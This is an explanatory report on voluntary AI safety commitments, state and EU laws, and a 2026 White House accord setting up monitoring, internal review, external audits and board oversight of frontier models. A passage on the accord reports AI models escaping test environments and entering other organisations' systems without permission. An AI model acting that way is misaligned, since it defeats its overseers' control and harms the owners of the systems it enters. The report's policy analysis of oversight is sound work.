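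The promises on societal risks were so broad that Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against the promise. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected. No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a $2 million fund for AI education, but the researchers judged that it covered what AI can do and not its nature, limitations or impact. That seems strict compared with how they treated Meta, and the wording of the commitments doesn't seem to settle either case.

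### Later promises to pause

Some companies later went further than the July 2023 commitments in their own safety frameworks, promising to pause if a model became dangerous and they couldn't make it safe. These separate promises are a harder test of self-regulation because a company that keeps them could lose its place in the market.

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risks, published grades for nine companies. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute's seven outside reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. Several of the reviewers are well-known advocates of stricter controls, so the grades partly reflect their view of how much safety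 is enough. It is easier to check whether a company has weakened a written pledge.

The best-documented case is Anthropic's. In February 2026 it removed from its Responsible Scaling Policy the core commitment to pause if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If Anthropic had found a model dangerous, it would have faced a ruinous slowdown while competitors carried on. Gallagher notes that Karnofsky did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure.

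OpenAI kept its rule but disputed what it meant. That same month it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had classed as "High" in cybersecurity capability. Gallagher argues that, under OpenAI's own framework, this classification should have triggered safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. It said it had no robust way to measure that ability. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous. No independent body was responsible for settling the dispute before the model went on sale.

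## Binding rules and a second voluntary accord, up to December 2026

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that made some safety reporting compulsory. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The reporting requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, probably more than any model then on sale had used. A company training such a model had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how it protected the model weights and the results of its red-teaming.

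These duties overlapped with the commitments on red-teaming and model weights. Companies now had to report, but the order set no safety standard that a model had to meet, and the reports went to the government, not the public. The order also directed federal agencies to write guidance. By July 2024, the National Institute of Standards and Technology had published final frameworks on managing the risks of generative AI, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024). The Commerce Department proposed a rule for quarterly reporting that September but had not completed it when Biden left office.

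President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than fifteen months after it was issued. Nobody withdrew the July 2023 commitments, which were the companies' own promises and not a legal act that Trump could cancel.

### What three states made compulsory

Congress passed nothing comparable, and the next binding rules came from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, secure unreleased model weights and use outside evaluators. The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

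The company still writes most of its own rules, as it would under self-regulation, but it can now be fined for breaking them. It can also weaken them if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, which a company can probably still do under the law by explaining the change. But a company that keeps such a promise in its framework and ignores it breaks the law.

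SB 53 also addresses late system cards by requiring a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time it deploys the model. Deployment includes most ways of making the model available to outsiders, so a company could hardly excuse a delay like Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the model a preview. However, the law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model.

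New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act*, published by The Paypers in November 2026, developers above the same revenue threshold will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of any covered company's annual revenue. Embarrassment and the risk of a public lawsuit may deter these companies more than the fine.

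Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is similar but also requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require such audits.

| July 2023 commitment | Nearest duty in the three state laws |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Publish how the company assesses catastrophic risks; annual independent audits in Illinois from 2028 |
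| Information sharing | Report serious incidents to the state, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York |
| Security of model weights | Publish security practices and follow them (California) |
| Bug bounties | None, though California protects employees who report dangers |
| Watermarks and provenance data | None |
| Public reporting | Publish a report with each new frontier model (California) |
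| Research on societal risks | None |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | None |

The laws focus on catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Bias, privacy and most harm to children fall outside that definition, although the July 2023 commitments mention all three. The revenue threshold would also probably exempt a signatory as small as Inflection from most of the duties.

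### Whether the state laws end the promises

The commitments were to lapse once regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force. The state laws probably don't end the commitments as a whole, since four of the eight have no counterpart in those laws. The preamble to the White House text also refers to future executive action and bipartisan legislation, which suggests that "regulations" meant federal rules.

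A company would have a better case for treating a single promise as finished. It could argue that the reporting duty in California's SB 53 has replaced the commitment to public reporting. But that commitment also requires companies to discuss a model's effects on fairness and bias, which SB 53 does not require. Using the clause this way would mainly free the company from the parts of the promise that California's law leaves out.

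If the reporting duties in Biden's executive order had been enough to end the red-teaming promise, nothing in the commitments would have revived it after Trump rescinded the order. No signatory appears to have argued this, and the commitments name no one to settle the question.

### Laws on marking AI-generated content

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic sound, images, video and text in a form that software can detect. This goes further than the July 2023 watermarking promise, which left out text. The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but a deal that EU negotiators reached that May gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December. A company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

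California's AI Transparency Act is closer to the original promise. It requires providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users to put hidden marks in images, video and sound, and to offer a free detection tool. State lawmakers set 2 August 2026 as its starting date too.

The signatories had also scored highest on marking, which fits Suresh Venkatasubramanian's view that promises can help bring about laws. But the European Commission had proposed disclosure rules for deepfakes in 2021, two years before the companies made these promises, so the score isn't strong evidence that the promises led to the laws.

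### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a new voluntary agreement with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX). Trump published the document as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", and its commitments are titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *AISN #83* (2026) that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

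Four of the seven companies that signed in July 2023 signed again, but Microsoft, Amazon and Inflection did not. Microsoft and Amazon build their own models and also sell access to other companies' models through their cloud services. Of the other signatories, Nvidia had joined the earlier commitments in September 2023, while xAI, a major developer, had never joined them.

The accord followed a series of security incidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic had disclosed four cases of its Claude models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, after reaching the internet from test environments. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed tests in which models got out of their test environments. The accord calls on companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

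- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep the model from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
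- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure the company acts on them

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NPR also reports that the companies were already doing some of this, or had promised to. Critics often raised the same objection in 2023.

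The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no legal duty. Duball found that the White House had announced no way to enforce it (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could pursue bad actors. Duball points out that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency that defenders of the 2023 promises had most relied on.

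Trump also told reporters that it was "very hard" for outsiders to get into such complex models. If so, that is a problem for the accord, which depends on an outside auditor doing much the same thing.

### Deadlines for December and January

In October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It told AI labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The 2023 commitments had no comparable body, but the accord gives the task force no penalties to impose.

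The accord had no deadlines until the task force met the companies and agreed on some, and the White House published these on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports them. By 31 December 2026, each of the six companies is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aims" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

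The dates are useful because outsiders can check whether companies meet most of them, such as the New Year deadline for announcing a roadmap. But the companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, and the pledge on board meetings is only an aim.

The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because a company must hire its auditor a month before it needs to have minimum standards for the auditor to apply. An auditor hired early could help improve the standards, but it would then be assessing controls it had helped design.

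### How the accord differs from the 2023 commitments

The accord partly meets critics' 2023 demands for dates, audits and proof of good security. The 2023 wording did not distinguish a serious testing programme from a token one, but an auditor with access to a company's systems could.

The red-teaming commitment applied to major public releases, whereas the new accord's controls also apply during training. Several of the 2026 incidents happened while companies were still testing their models, so a commitment limited to public releases could have missed them.

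In other respects the accord is much narrower. The four layers, as Mascellino describes them, include no promise to mark AI-generated content or to publish a report on each model. They also leave out bug bounties, bias and the protection of children. The auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's board, and the company doesn't have to show them to anyone else.

The lack of publication makes the accord harder for outsiders to check. Researchers doing a study like that of Wang and colleagues could confirm that a company had hired an auditor and held a board meeting, but they might learn little about what the auditor found. California's reporting duty will fill part of this gap. The 2023 commitments also remain in place, so five of the six companies, all except xAI, are still committed to publishing reports.

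### Who checks the auditors

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes the accord but objects that it doesn't define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. In her example, a developer hires a firm for a narrow review and receives a favourable report. Customers might take the report as approval of the whole system, even if major risks were outside the review's scope. If the firm had helped to design the controls, it would be judging its own work.

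Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties, and independent checks on the quality of the auditors' work. She also argues that auditing needs two kinds of expertise, because neither technical evaluators nor professional auditors are automatically qualified to assess everything. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how people attack them, while professional auditors know how to examine a company's governance and evidence.

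Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI audits, so it would probably benefit from rules that favoured accredited auditors. The summary of Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, acknowledges that a credible audit market would also protect careful auditors "from being undercut by those who don't" do the work properly. Despite this commercial interest, the problem is real, because the company chooses and pays its auditor and, without minimum standards, can choose a cheap and undemanding one.

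Two of the signatories began admitting outside evaluators before the December deadlines. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced employee-like access for six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. All four can publish independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

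### Is self-policing enough?

Reactions to the accord largely repeated the dispute of 2023. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as Basu reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was more modest, telling reporters that "this is a start". Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the framework "in many ways a positive step" but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

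Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The December deadlines don't change this, because the minimum standards due in January are internal to each company.

Alex Pascal, executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, rejected the approach altogether. He told NPR that the only way to reduce the harm to Americans was through "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers. He reasons that companies make unsafe decisions because they are racing one another, and that the public bears the harm. An auditor can tell a board that a model is dangerous, but the board must still decide whether to let a competitor get ahead. Liability would make the company pay for more of the harm, which would give the board a financial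 reason to act on the auditor's warning.

Pascal's remedy needs lawmakers to act, as EPIC's did in 2023. Duball says Congress is at an impasse, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological change had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier House report on AI. By 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals that would let the government block dangerous models (the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft SAFE AI Act), but none had become law.
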